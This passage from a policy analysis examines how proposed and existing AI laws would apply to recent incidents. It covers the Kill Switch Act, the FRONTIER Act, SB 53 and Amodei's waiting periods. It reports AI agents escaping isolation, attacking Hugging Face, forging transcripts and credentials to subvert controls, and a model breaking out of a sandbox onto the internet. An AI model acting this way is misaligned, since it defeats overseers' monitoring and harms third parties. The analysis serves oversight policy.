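The administration said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could not do this without making the model worse at programming. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to the company's account in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The dates alone do not show whether Anthropic fixed the jailbreak or the government dropped the condition.

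This episode weakens the argument that the government needs a new law to act quickly, since Commerce stopped two leading models on a Friday evening. It gives more support to the fear that the government will use such power arbitrarily, because Commerce gave a vague public reason and left rival models with similar abilities alone. A month later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and no comparable order followed.

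Homeland Security would have struggled to use the Kill Switch Act against Fable, because nobody reported that the model had hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. A user had talked it into helping. If the department had issued an order anyway, Anthropic could have petitioned by June 14 and had an answer by June 19, 11 days before the restrictions ended, though the department might also not have replied.

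The FRONTIER Act would eventually have required Commerce to explain in writing why Fable posed an imminent catastrophic risk when GPT-5.5 apparently did not. Anthropic's draft would have required Commerce to persuade a judge of much the same thing. Either requirement would probably have exposed a weak case, but a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act might still have taken the models offline for a while.

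The government could still avoid all three procedures by using export controls again. Even the ban on "other" agencies in Anthropic's draft would not clearly bind Commerce, which issued the June order. It would make more sense to require written reasons and prompt court review for any order that takes a model out of use, whichever law the government relies on, than to abolish export controls on models. The government might need those controls for an unforeseen danger.

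### Which triggers the states could keep

Most of the federal proposals would also limit state AI laws (preemption), which could freeze or remove the triggers in those laws. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, while letting them regulate use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

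The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The word "new" is ambiguous. If it means obligations enacted after the federal law, SB 53 could stay as it is, but California could not widen its definition of a critical safety incident, even though Newsom has asked his agencies how to do so. If it means obligations that go beyond the federal requirements, parts of SB 53 might also be preempted.

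On November 19, Trahan instead proposed a federal law that would preempt weaker state laws and keep more protective ones "to create a federal floor". She described it in a new section-by-section summary, but Broadband Breakfast found that no bill text had followed. Lieu also opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules. Amodei now agrees that a federal law should mainly be a floor, according to passages in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He adds that obeying such a law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

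A federal floor is clearly better for states that want to fix a bad trigger, but someone still has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a federal law required reports of every escape from a test, with 30 days to file them. SB 53 covers far fewer incidents but allows at most 15 days, so each law would be stricter in one respect. Congress could avoid most of the argument by requiring that the laws be compared one requirement at a time, which would keep both the broader definition and the shorter deadline.

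Federal preemption could also affect a state's ability to stop a model. California's suit against OpenAI seeks an injunction, which might restrict the company's conduct, depending on its terms. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, reports that the FRONTIER Act would preserve state authority over consumer protection, so an injunction under California's unfair competition law might survive preemption. In the Senate talks, the part of the bill that involves federal courts would also block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

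### What a ban on superintelligence would need

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress has put comprehensive regulations in place. Sanders compares AI development to a car heading for a cliff, where easing off the accelerator isn't enough.

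Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. The ban is also hard to define, because AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Casar puts it, is not the same as AI that is smarter than people. AI smarter than people might obey every instruction, and a mediocre system could be very hard to remove if it copied itself across the internet.

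A definition based on human ability has to specify which humans and which tasks. If beating people at any one intellectual task makes a system superintelligent, chess programs qualified in the 1990s. Requiring a system to beat people at every task would keep it legal as long as it had a single weakness, which a developer could leave in place. A workable test would probably name a set of dangerous tasks, such as AI research and hacking, and compare the system with teams of experts. It would also have to fix how many copies may work together and how much computing power they get, because a large group of copies can do more than a single copy.

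Timing is the harder problem, because a law against creating something needs a trigger that comes before the thing exists. A test of the finished system would only confirm that the developer had already broken the law. The ban would therefore need a lower warning threshold at which training must stop. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has a similar requirement, since it defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above "a specified capability level".

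The position of the warning line depends on how fast AI improves between tests. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's estimate that the length of task its models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. Suppose, for illustration, that the law banned systems able to complete tasks that take a person 1,000 hours, and that developers tested every three months. Task length would grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, between tests, so the warning line could be no higher than about 595 hours. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to two months, the line would have to drop to about 354 hours, and regulators would need to lower it before they knew that progress had accelerated.

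The temporary pause would be easier to apply because it would start when the law took effect. Nobody would have to recognise superintelligence or prove that a particular model was dangerous. The law would still need to define "advanced" development, perhaps by training compute, which has its own difficulties. It would also need a clear end point. Lawmakers could disagree for years about whether their regulations were comprehensive, and developers would not know when they could resume unless the bill named an official or a specific statute to settle the question.

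## Fixed waiting periods before a new model is used

Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026, proposes that a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" not be used to improve later frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This rule is much milder than a ban or a general pause. Merger law similarly makes companies wait before they complete a large deal.

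The proposal targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. If each generation speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate until people can no longer follow it. A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations, however fast the models work. Amodei acknowledges that AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. He wants to prevent the extreme case, where models build their successors without any human involvement. He thinks models may be able to do this in the near future.

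In August, AI Futures Project suggested a stricter version, in which only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier could do AI research. It thought that, among other advantages, this would make a new model wait before it could sabotage that research or align its successor to itself.

### How much would a wait slow development?

Suppose a developer takes two, four or six months to build each generation, with 30 days to a month. Suppose also that it cannot start on the next generation until the wait ends, and that the wait does nothing to shorten the work that follows. The time between generations would then be:

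| Without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 74 days (+23%) | 120 days (+100%) | 150 days (+150%) |
| 120 days | 134 days (+12%) | 180 days (+50%) | 210 days (+75%) |
| 180 days | 194 days (+8%) | 240 days (+33%) | 270 days (+50%) |

The wait matters most when development is fastest. Even if AI cut the time needed to develop a model to almost nothing, a 90-day wait would limit the developer to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would limit it to 26.

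The table overstates the delay, because researchers could carry on with the previous model in the meantime. If the older model lets them work at a fraction r of the speed they would reach with the new one, then:

time between generations = time without a wait + wait × (1 − r)

With a four-month cycle, a 60-day wait and an r of 0.8, each generation would take only 12 days longer. A wait therefore has little effect unless new models are much better at research than the ones they replace. AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to delay research very little.

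A waiting period would probably have a modest effect at present. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and reported on November 5 that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and it thought about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. On the central figures, losing all help from AI would cut the pace from 2 times the earlier rate to 1.2 times. Fourteen days at the slower pace would lose 14 × 0.8/2, or 5.6 days of progress at the current pace. The actual loss would be smaller because older models would still be available.

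In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. The delay to the automation of AI research is roughly the length of one wait, probably because researchers in his model keep working with older AI, whereas the table adds a full wait for every generation.

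### What Anthropic has adopted

Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. For 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

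The six-week delay to pretraining is a separate measure that affects one training run. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile blog post, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

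But Anthropic did not stop its other research, so it could keep running smaller experiments and improving its methods. Lifland's model gives a delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The wait may have done more for security. Amodei says it helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

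Tech Trenches says nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. That may be too strong, because METR's evaluators were inside the company until October 29 and might have seen the schedule. Anthropic also told investors in its October 26 share prospectus that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The 14-day rule has no comparable backing. Tech Trenches found nothing in the essay about anyone checking the wait or logging which jobs used the new model.

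### Which models would have to wait?

Less than two weeks before Amodei's essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what pacing AI development means or how it would work. A waiting period is at least a specific answer, but it depends on several phrases that developers could interpret in their own favour.

The 14-day wait starts "after training", but developers save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training and may continue training it after release. On a narrow reading, a model is new only when the developer declares it finished. Researchers could then use a nearly finished checkpoint before the wait began, and perhaps also during it, if they argued that the checkpoint was a different model. A developer could also declare a model finished, let the 14 days pass, and then resume training it.

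On a broad reading, every checkpoint is a new model with its own waiting period. The disruption would be limited, because researchers could always use the version from 14 or 60 days earlier. Taken literally, however, this reading would forbid ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own latest attempts. A better rule would allow capability research only with versions whose weights had been fixed for the full waiting period, but would exempt the attempts a model makes within its own training run. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait covers every incremental improvement, so the narrow reading would produce a shorter delay than he predicts.

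"Advances the frontier" could refer to the whole industry's frontier or to the developer's own. If a model has to beat every rival, the company in second place never has to wait. A model that excels at AI research but is mediocre at everything else might also avoid the waiting period if the developer measures the frontier with a general benchmark. A definition that covers any model that beats its developer's previous best at anything would include trivial updates.

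Amodei's proposed law exempts trivial updates by covering only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, but a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If a 10 per cent gain on some test counted as significant, a developer could make four updates of 5 per cent each, for a total gain of about 22 per cent, without triggering a wait. Frequent updates are realistic, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. The law could instead use tests of AI research to compare each new model with the developer's best model that has already completed its wait. Small gains would then add up until they triggered a new wait.

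Older models have to be exempt, or the wait would become close to a ban on AI-assisted research. Smaller models are harder to exempt, because a developer could use its new model to train a small student model and put the student to work the same day. A narrow reading of the rule would not cover the student, since it is a separate model and behind the frontier, but a broad reading would cover anything that has learned from the new model, which could include an older model that only received a research plan from it. The law could give a student the same waiting period as its newest teacher, and treat plans and code written by the new model as that model's own work. An older model that had received nothing from the new one could then stay in use.

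Even with these repairs, a developer could make up for some of the lost time by running many more copies of the older model. Preventing this would require a limit on the computing power used for AI research. Lifland favours such a limit, but Amodei prefers the safety thresholds in his outline.

### Safety research or capability research?

The exemption for safety work is probably the hardest part to draft. Suppose a new model builds a tool that detects wrong answers. The safety team can use it to catch a model that is deceiving people, but the training team can also reward correct answers with it, which makes the next model more capable.

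Anthropic's rule covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities. On a narrow reading, it applies only when the team intends to improve capabilities, so the company could build a tool as a safety project and use it in training the next day. On a broad reading, any work that might make a future model more capable has to wait, whatever its purpose. This could stop much useful safety work in the weeks when researchers most need to study the new model.

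AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and thinks regulators would struggle to separate the two because developers know far more about the research. The amount of work to classify is also huge, since Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei would let an evaluator decide where the line between safety and capability work falls. That is better than letting the developer decide, but the evaluator would need access to the logs and enough time to read them.

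AI Futures Project has two other ideas. One is to make developers publish their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to disguise capability work as safety research, because its competitors would benefit too. But researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's most advanced systems, for fear of revealing how those systems work. The other idea is to drop the exemptions altogether if they prove too complex or too easy to abuse. This would simplify enforcement, but even safety testing would have to wait or rely on older models.

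A compromise would be to restrict how a developer uses the results. The safety team could build its answer-checking tool on the fifth day and immediately use it to monitor existing models, but nobody could use it to train a more capable model until the wait ended. Evaluators would then have to check what went into the next training run, which is easier than judging a researcher's intent. Some knowledge would still leak during the two-month wait, because researchers would remember what they learned from safety experiments.

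### Too weak, or too costly?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day rule is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. The rule would then gain 84 days (6 × 14), and he considers even this optimistic. On the same assumptions, a 90-day wait would gain about 18 months. He wants Anthropic to stop, and criticises it for refusing to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same.

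Amodei replies that the 14 days are a "first small step", and that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". This is a good argument for a law, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days instead of 60. He could point to the narrow gap between the leading companies, but on METR's central figures, a 60-day wait would now set progress back by at most 24 days per model, and less if researchers used older models in the meantime. Anthropic could probably accept a longer wait than it has offered, although the setback would grow as AI took over more of the research.

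Other critics think the proposal would protect the companies that already lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that regulating laboratories with "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and shut others out. Tech Trenches says a company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same burden as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt.

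The objection is stronger against audits and embedded evaluators than against the wait, which imposes delay more than expense. If the wait applied only to models that beat the whole industry, it would even help challengers by holding back the leader while they caught up.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials in charge. This is unfair about the power to block models, since Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for that. But an agency could still lengthen the wait for only some developers, so any extension should apply equally to every developer with a model of similar ability.

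Freedom Bunker asks why Anthropic should slow down when Google and China will not. A federal law would bind Google, so the objection about Google applies only to a voluntary delay. China is a more serious problem. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and a five-month delay, Lifland's upper estimate, would use up much of that. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. These include tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres.

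AI Futures Project offers some support for this, noting that Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms and would progress more slowly without new ones to copy. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped entirely. A wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that year, but the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires would not, so he wants an agreement with China.

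## Whether internal use, testing and limited release count as deployment

Amodei's waiting period would restrict what a developer does with a model internally. Many existing duties begin later, when the developer deploys the model. The laws differ on whether deployment includes internal use, testing, or release to a few chosen customers, partly because people disagree about when a model becomes dangerous.

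The case for waiting until release is that most misuse requires access to the model, which criminals don't have while it stays in the laboratory. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them. Release is also a public event with a date, so a regulator can easily check whether the developer filed its paperwork beforehand.

Those who want an earlier trigger cite the risks of using models inside the company. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public version has. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports how often, after the breach, a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT.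 OpenAI took these measurements itself, on one benchmark, but they suggest that a model can be far more dangerous inside the company than in customers' hands. Loss of control requires no outside users, so release is a poor trigger for duties about it, though a reasonable one for duties about misuse.

### What the laws mean by deployment

Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software" (quoted from Counsel Stack's copy of the law). The developer's own use never counts as deployment, however extensive. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that counted a developer's own use, except for training and evaluation, but the amended act closely follows California's wording.

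Under the EU AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, even for free. It puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system to someone for first use or starts using the system itself. A company's own use can therefore count as putting a system into service, but the duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on whether the model has been placed on the market.

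The European Commission's 2025 guidelines narrow this gap. They treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that runs part of a commercial chatbot would probably qualify. A model that only helps to train its successor is harder to classify, because the developer could argue that no current product depends on it and the Commission could respond that a future product will.

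| Text | Event that counts | The company's own use | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Making a model available to a third party | Does not count | Outside access mainly for development or evaluation does not count |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same | Does not count | The same |
| EU AI Act | First supply on the EU market | Counts if essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights | Exempt before the model reaches the market, except in real-world conditions |
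| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident at a company that offers such technology to others | Appears to count | Incidents during structured testing do not count |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Using or releasing a model | Counted | Training and reasonable evaluation were exempt |

California nearly adopted an earlier trigger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1047 as requiring risk assessments before developers used or released a model. According to the summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database, the bill would also have barred a developer from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted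 the original.

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, but its duty to report critical safety incidents applies to any frontier model, released or not. The definition of "deploy" therefore did not cause the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed.

### What California learns about internal use

SB 53 deals with internal use separately. A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The developer also sends summaries covering this risk to the Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it sets in writing, according to the office's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

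Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that periodic reports remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. These reports also cover models that the company never intends to release. But a developer that finishes a model the day after it files a summary could use that model for nearly three months before the next summary is due, and longer if it has chosen a slower schedule. The act also requires a summary of "any assessment" without specifying how thorough the assessment must be.

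The limits on sharing the summaries are a further weakness. The reporting section, as published on Counsel Stack, lets the state pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. It does not list the summaries on internal use, and it allows only staff with a specific need to know to see them. Secrecy may make developers more candid, and the summaries could be useful to a thief. But Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because these assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and state agencies often lack the expertise to act on it.

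### New and substantially modified models

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law does not define "substantially modified". A developer could read it as covering only a major retraining, or as covering any update that makes the model noticeably more capable.

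U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does define the equivalent term, substantial modification, as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

Each text may miss a change that the other covers. If a developer gives a model another round of training that doubles its success at hacking, then offers it through the same interface on the same terms, California's SB 53 clearly covers the change. The federal definition might not, because the model has changed but the way the developer deploys it has not. If the developer instead leaves the weights alone and switches off the hacking filters for some customers, the federal definition fits well, but one can argue that under SB 53 this is still the same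 version of the same model.

Neither text makes clear where to start measuring a change, so a developer might avoid both definitions by making a series of small updates. A developer could avoid Amodei's waiting period in the same way.

### The Hugging Face breach under the Kill Switch Act

The model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal-only research prototype, according to an update to OpenAI's first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it. A rule that requires checks before release would not have covered this model, however strict the checks, because OpenAI never planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part. Its agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

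METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scoring them. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13, so the report depends on OpenAI's account for what happened before and after.

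Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would cover these events depends first on whom it regulates. Broadband Breakfast describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, but the July 13 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives applies that condition to the company. A covered company must offer "such technology" to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, while the definition of covered technology mentions only the cost of the computing power. On a broad reading, a company that qualifies through its public products is also responsible for its unreleased systems. On a narrow reading, "such technology" means the particular system on sale, so the bill would not cover them. The broad reading seems better because the bill elsewhere refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which suggests that one company could have several.

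The bill's exemption for "red-teaming or other structured testing" is a bigger obstacle, and Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concludes that the breach would "probably not" count. The drafters presumably did not have this case in mind. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, although the sponsors later cited the breach in support of the bill.

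The exemption arguably doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define. OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still running during the attack, so everything the agents did was part of the test.

If the exemption does not apply, the remaining requirements are fairly easy to meet. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend, which is enough for a "loss-of-control scenario" because the definition sets no minimum level of damage. So a company's duty to report and the government's power to order a shutdown could depend on the meaning of three undefined words.

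The bill might cover the earlier events more easily than the attack itself. According to OpenAI, agents in training runs in May and June had already found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. Training is not obviously a test, but reinforcement learning involves setting tasks and scoring every attempt, so a developer could plausibly call it structured testing. If that argument succeeded, the exemption would cover much of a modern model's development.

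### The breach under SB 53

SB 53's exception covers only tests meant to provoke deception, so a hacking test probably doesn't qualify. The training runs in May and June were not evaluations of deception either.

It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI in order "to subvert the controls or monitoring". METR found that the agents researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful forgery. All the forgery it saw was small-scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved the task.

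On a narrow reading, a scorer measures performance and does not monitor the model, so cheating it does not subvert monitoring. On a broad reading, forging the transcripts subverts monitoring whatever the motive, because the developer relies on them to know what its model did. The broad reading fits the purpose of the clause better. The scorer never made the check, but that matters little because the clause concerns what the deception was for, not whether it worked.

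OpenAI says its usual monitors of the models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations. Unfortunately, this helps the company's legal position, because a developer that monitors less leaves less monitoring for a model to subvert. But SB 53 also covers deception that subverts controls, and the evidence for that is stronger. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal systems on July 13. Forging credentials is a deceptive technique on almost any reading, and access restrictions are plainly controls.

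The remaining condition is "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI can argue that the breach is weak evidence of risk from its products, because their usual safeguards greatly reduce this behaviour. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing a model, and the breach occurred during development work that lacked these safeguards. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that nobody directed. How a court would rule is uncertain, but the deception and evaluation conditions look less doubtful than they did in July, so the main dispute is now the increase in risk.

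The FRONTIER Act would avoid most of this argument. Its incident definition includes loss of control without any injury, and its exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category. A developer might still object that, under the bill, a foundation model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and that a research prototype is neither. That objection would be weak if the model had broken into another company's servers, but stronger if it had misbehaved entirely inside the laboratory.

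### Release to selected customers

Developers increasingly release their most capable models in stages. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first and kept its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. There is a good safety reason to do this. OpenAI argues that security teams need such models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and it brought Hugging Face into its restricted-access programme after the breach.

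SB 53 sets no minimum number of customers for deployment, so a developer that gives a model to one bank for ordinary work has deployed it and must publish a transparency report. The act makes an exception for access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, but it does not specify whose purpose matters.

Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model to 50 companies, which use it to repair their own software and send back comments. Because the customers' purpose is to repair software, the report is due on a broad reading of "deploy". The developer could reply that its own purpose is to see how the model behaves before a wider release. It could strengthen that claim by calling the customers testers and putting a feedback form in the contract. But the customers' conduct is better evidence than the labels in the contract. If they pay for the model, run it on live systems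 and would keep using it without the feedback form, evaluation is probably not the primary purpose.

Developers could still stage their releases if limited release counted as deployment. The transparency report describes the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarises risk assessments, and developers should have done most of that work before any outsider gets access. A developer may be reluctant to publish details of a model whose hacking capabilities it is trying to keep from the public, but that concern hardly justifies a long delay in publication.

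The later stages of release are harder to cover. Expanding from 50 customers to 50 million may greatly increase the danger of misuse, but the model is no longer new, and if its weights are unchanged it may not count as modified. SB 53 would then require nothing further. EU law has a similar problem because only the first supply counts as placing a model on the market. The FRONTIER Act does better because a large expansion could count as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, though the bill's examples concern features and weights, not the number of users.

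A definition that counts any outside access as deployment also doesn't cover the company's own use. A developer could run thousands of copies of a model internally for months without giving anyone else access.

### Should tests be exempt?

Developers need to provoke bad behaviour to learn about it. OpenAI switched off its filters to find out the most its models could do, and it uses the results to decide which safeguards a released model needs. A test of whether a model will lie has to give it an opportunity to lie. If every such lie required a report to the state, the reports would mostly describe experiments that worked as planned. Developers might also test less aggressively, especially if their competitors could use the reports against them.

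The law could preserve all of this freedom for developers by exempting the behaviour that a test sets out to provoke, but not effects outside the test, including those on other people. OpenAI would then have to file a report because its models entered Hugging Face, but writing attacks or attacking the practice targets would not by itself require one.

An earlier case shows why the distinction is sometimes hard to draw. In April, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. It did so, and then also found a way to reach the wider internet. That last step was not part of the challenge, although a developer could plausibly say that someone who asks a model to escape should expect it to reach the internet.

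Developers should not have to report every effect a model has outside a test. OpenAI says that its agents also used ordinary public websites, such as services for sharing text and taking screenshots, without breaking into them. A duty to report each visit would produce many useless reports. Unauthorised access to somebody else's system or account is a more sensible threshold, and applying it does not require anyone to decide whether the model was being deceptive.

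OpenAI now supports something close to this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that SB 53 require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would count only conduct that might both get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. The words "training or evaluation" would close the main gap, and a potential breach would count even if no harm had occurred. But the request is for monitoring, and the state would learn nothing from that unless developers also had to report what they found.

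Requiring both conditions would leave another gap. In its July update, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage. If such an account contained nothing confidential, a model could take it over and use it against others without meeting OpenAI's definition. Requiring only one of the two conditions would cover that case, but would also lead to some reports about accounts that nobody had used for years.

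Aggregated reports could ease the fear that reporting rules will discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that a developer that looks hard for problems does not suffer for finding them. This would work for failures that stay inside the laboratory, because the state mostly needs to know how often they occur. It would work less well for a real intrusion, because the victim needs to know which company's model was responsible and what it took. According to The Next Web, Meta also disclosed a breakout from testing within days of OpenAI's announcement, and none of these incidents triggered California's law. The public therefore still learns about escapes from tests largely from companies that choose to disclose them and victims that notice them.

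## Do firms arrange their affairs to stay below a threshold?

It is so far only a prediction that developers will end training runs just short of 10^26 operations to avoid reporting them. But three other fields have had numerical thresholds for longer, and in each, some people have arranged their affairs to stay below them. American companies have had to report large mergers since the 1970s, and banks have had to report large cash transactions for about as long. Since 2022, chipmakers have needed a licence to sell their fastest AI chips to China.

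### How merger notification works

Before 1976, American companies that expected trouble from antitrust regulators often merged quietly and combined their operations before anyone could object. Such mergers were very hard to undo. Stapp (2019) describes one challenge that took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times, in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*.

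The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government before completing a large deal and then wait, usually for 30 days, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department decide whether to investigate. If the agencies want more information, they make a "second request", which extends the wait. The size threshold was originally $15 million. Congress raised it to $50 million in 2001, and it has since grown with the national economy to $134 million, according to the economist Thomas Wollmann's 2026 summary of *How to Get Away with Merger*. A merger exempt from notification can still be illegal, but the agencies have to find out about it themselves.

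A company can also restart the waiting period, a practice known as "pull and refile". The FTC's *Tips on Withdrawing and Refiling an HSR Premerger Notification Filing* (2025) says that a buyer may withdraw its filing at any time. According to the National Law Review, a buyer that refiles within two business days restarts the 30 days and pays no second fee. A buyer that withdrew at the end of the period would wait about 60 days in total. Companies accept the longer wait because a second request would usually take more time and money, and the FTC says its staff sometimes decide during the extra weeks that they don't need one.

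This restart is not evasion, because it gives the regulator more time.

### What happened when the threshold rose

The 2001 threshold increase was large and sudden, so its effects were fairly easy to study. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compared the deals it exempted with larger deals that companies had to report both before and after. It also compared mergers within an industry, which are more likely to reduce competition, with all other mergers. If the state of the economy explained the changes, merger activity should have changed similarly across the groups.

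After some mergers became exempt from reporting to antitrust authorities, investigations of them fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers a year. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) says that over ten years the exemption concentrated more than $50 billion of US output.

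The companies went ahead with mergers that they would probably not have attempted if they had had to report them. This was a response to a threshold, but it differs somewhat from what critics of SB 53 fear, because Congress had raised the threshold above the size of these deals and the companies did not need to shrink them to avoid reporting.

Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers, but not that the mergers did harm. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they shared an industry code, but these codes are very broad. Stapp cites a study of 80 price-fixing indictments, which found that the industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market in 52 of them. Companies may also have bought more small firms simply because the paperwork had become cheaper. Blocked mergers were too rare to settle the matter, at about 13 a year before the change and 9 a year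 after it.

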